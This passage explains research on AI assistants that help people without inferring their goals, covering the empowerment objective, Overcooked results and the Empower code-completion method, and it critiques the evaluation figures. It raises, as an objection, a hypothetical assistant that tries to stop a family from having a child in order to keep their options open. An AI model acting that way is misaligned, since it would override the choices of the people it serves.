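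Real users aren't necessarily harder to help, though. When Qian and colleagues tested their trained models in the guessing game, the smaller model scored 0.61 with GPT-4o as the simulated user and 0.78 with people. GPT-4o usually gave very short answers such as "yes" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as cooperative and offered hints. This is encouraging, but a person playing a guessing game is more likely to volunteer hints than someone who just wants their program to work.

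### Helping without guessing the goal

A different proposal avoids inferring the goal altogether. The assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which means how much their actions affect what happens next. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure this by the mutual information between the person's action and a later state:

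$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a person at a junction turns left or right with equal probability. If an obstacle sends them into the left-hand room either way, the mutual information between their choice and the room they reach is zero. Once the assistant removes the obstacle, the choice determines the room, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The assistant can earn this reward without knowing which room the person wants. It also can't lose reward for a sensible action just because the hidden goal turned out to be unlikely.

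Myers and colleagues tested this in the cooking game *Overcooked*, with a simulated person rather than real people. Their assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens. An assistant that tried to infer the person's reward scored 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2, and one that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, greater empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states. In MBAG, the assistant can help because goals aren't spread evenly.

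The main objection is that people don't always want more influence over the future. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant that aimed only to keep options open might try to stop them. A related problem arises at the junction if the person *always* turns left. The mutual information there is then zero whatever the assistant does, so the assistant gains nothing there by removing an obstacle from the left-hand path, even though that is the help the person needs. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds that increasing one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's.

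Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. It takes existing programs and cuts each one off at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation of $i$ tokens (words or parts of words) for which

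$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation as a whole must have a probability of at least 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 50%, the first three together have a probability of 92%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 46%. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop. This is ordinary supervised training on recorded text, so it avoids the noisy rewards of PPO.

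Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a language model as the programmer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower's success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative. In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would rather use Empower than a version of the original model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted.

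However, the version in the study used $\eta = 4$, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16. The assistant can therefore make three choices for the programmer in a single suggestion, even if each is as uncertain as a coin toss. Empower also made fewer suggestions than the other assistant, about 208 per person instead of 333. Multiplying by the acceptance rates gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. Participants may have liked Empower mostly because it interrupted them less.

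This version is open to the same objection as the MBAG assistant that only predicted the human's next action, because the most predictable text is often the text that programmers need least help with. Such predictions are better used for code completion, since typing takes time even when the programmer knows what to write. But text can also be hard to predict without being important. A variable may have many plausible names, and an assistant that stops there leaves the programmer a decision that hardly matters.
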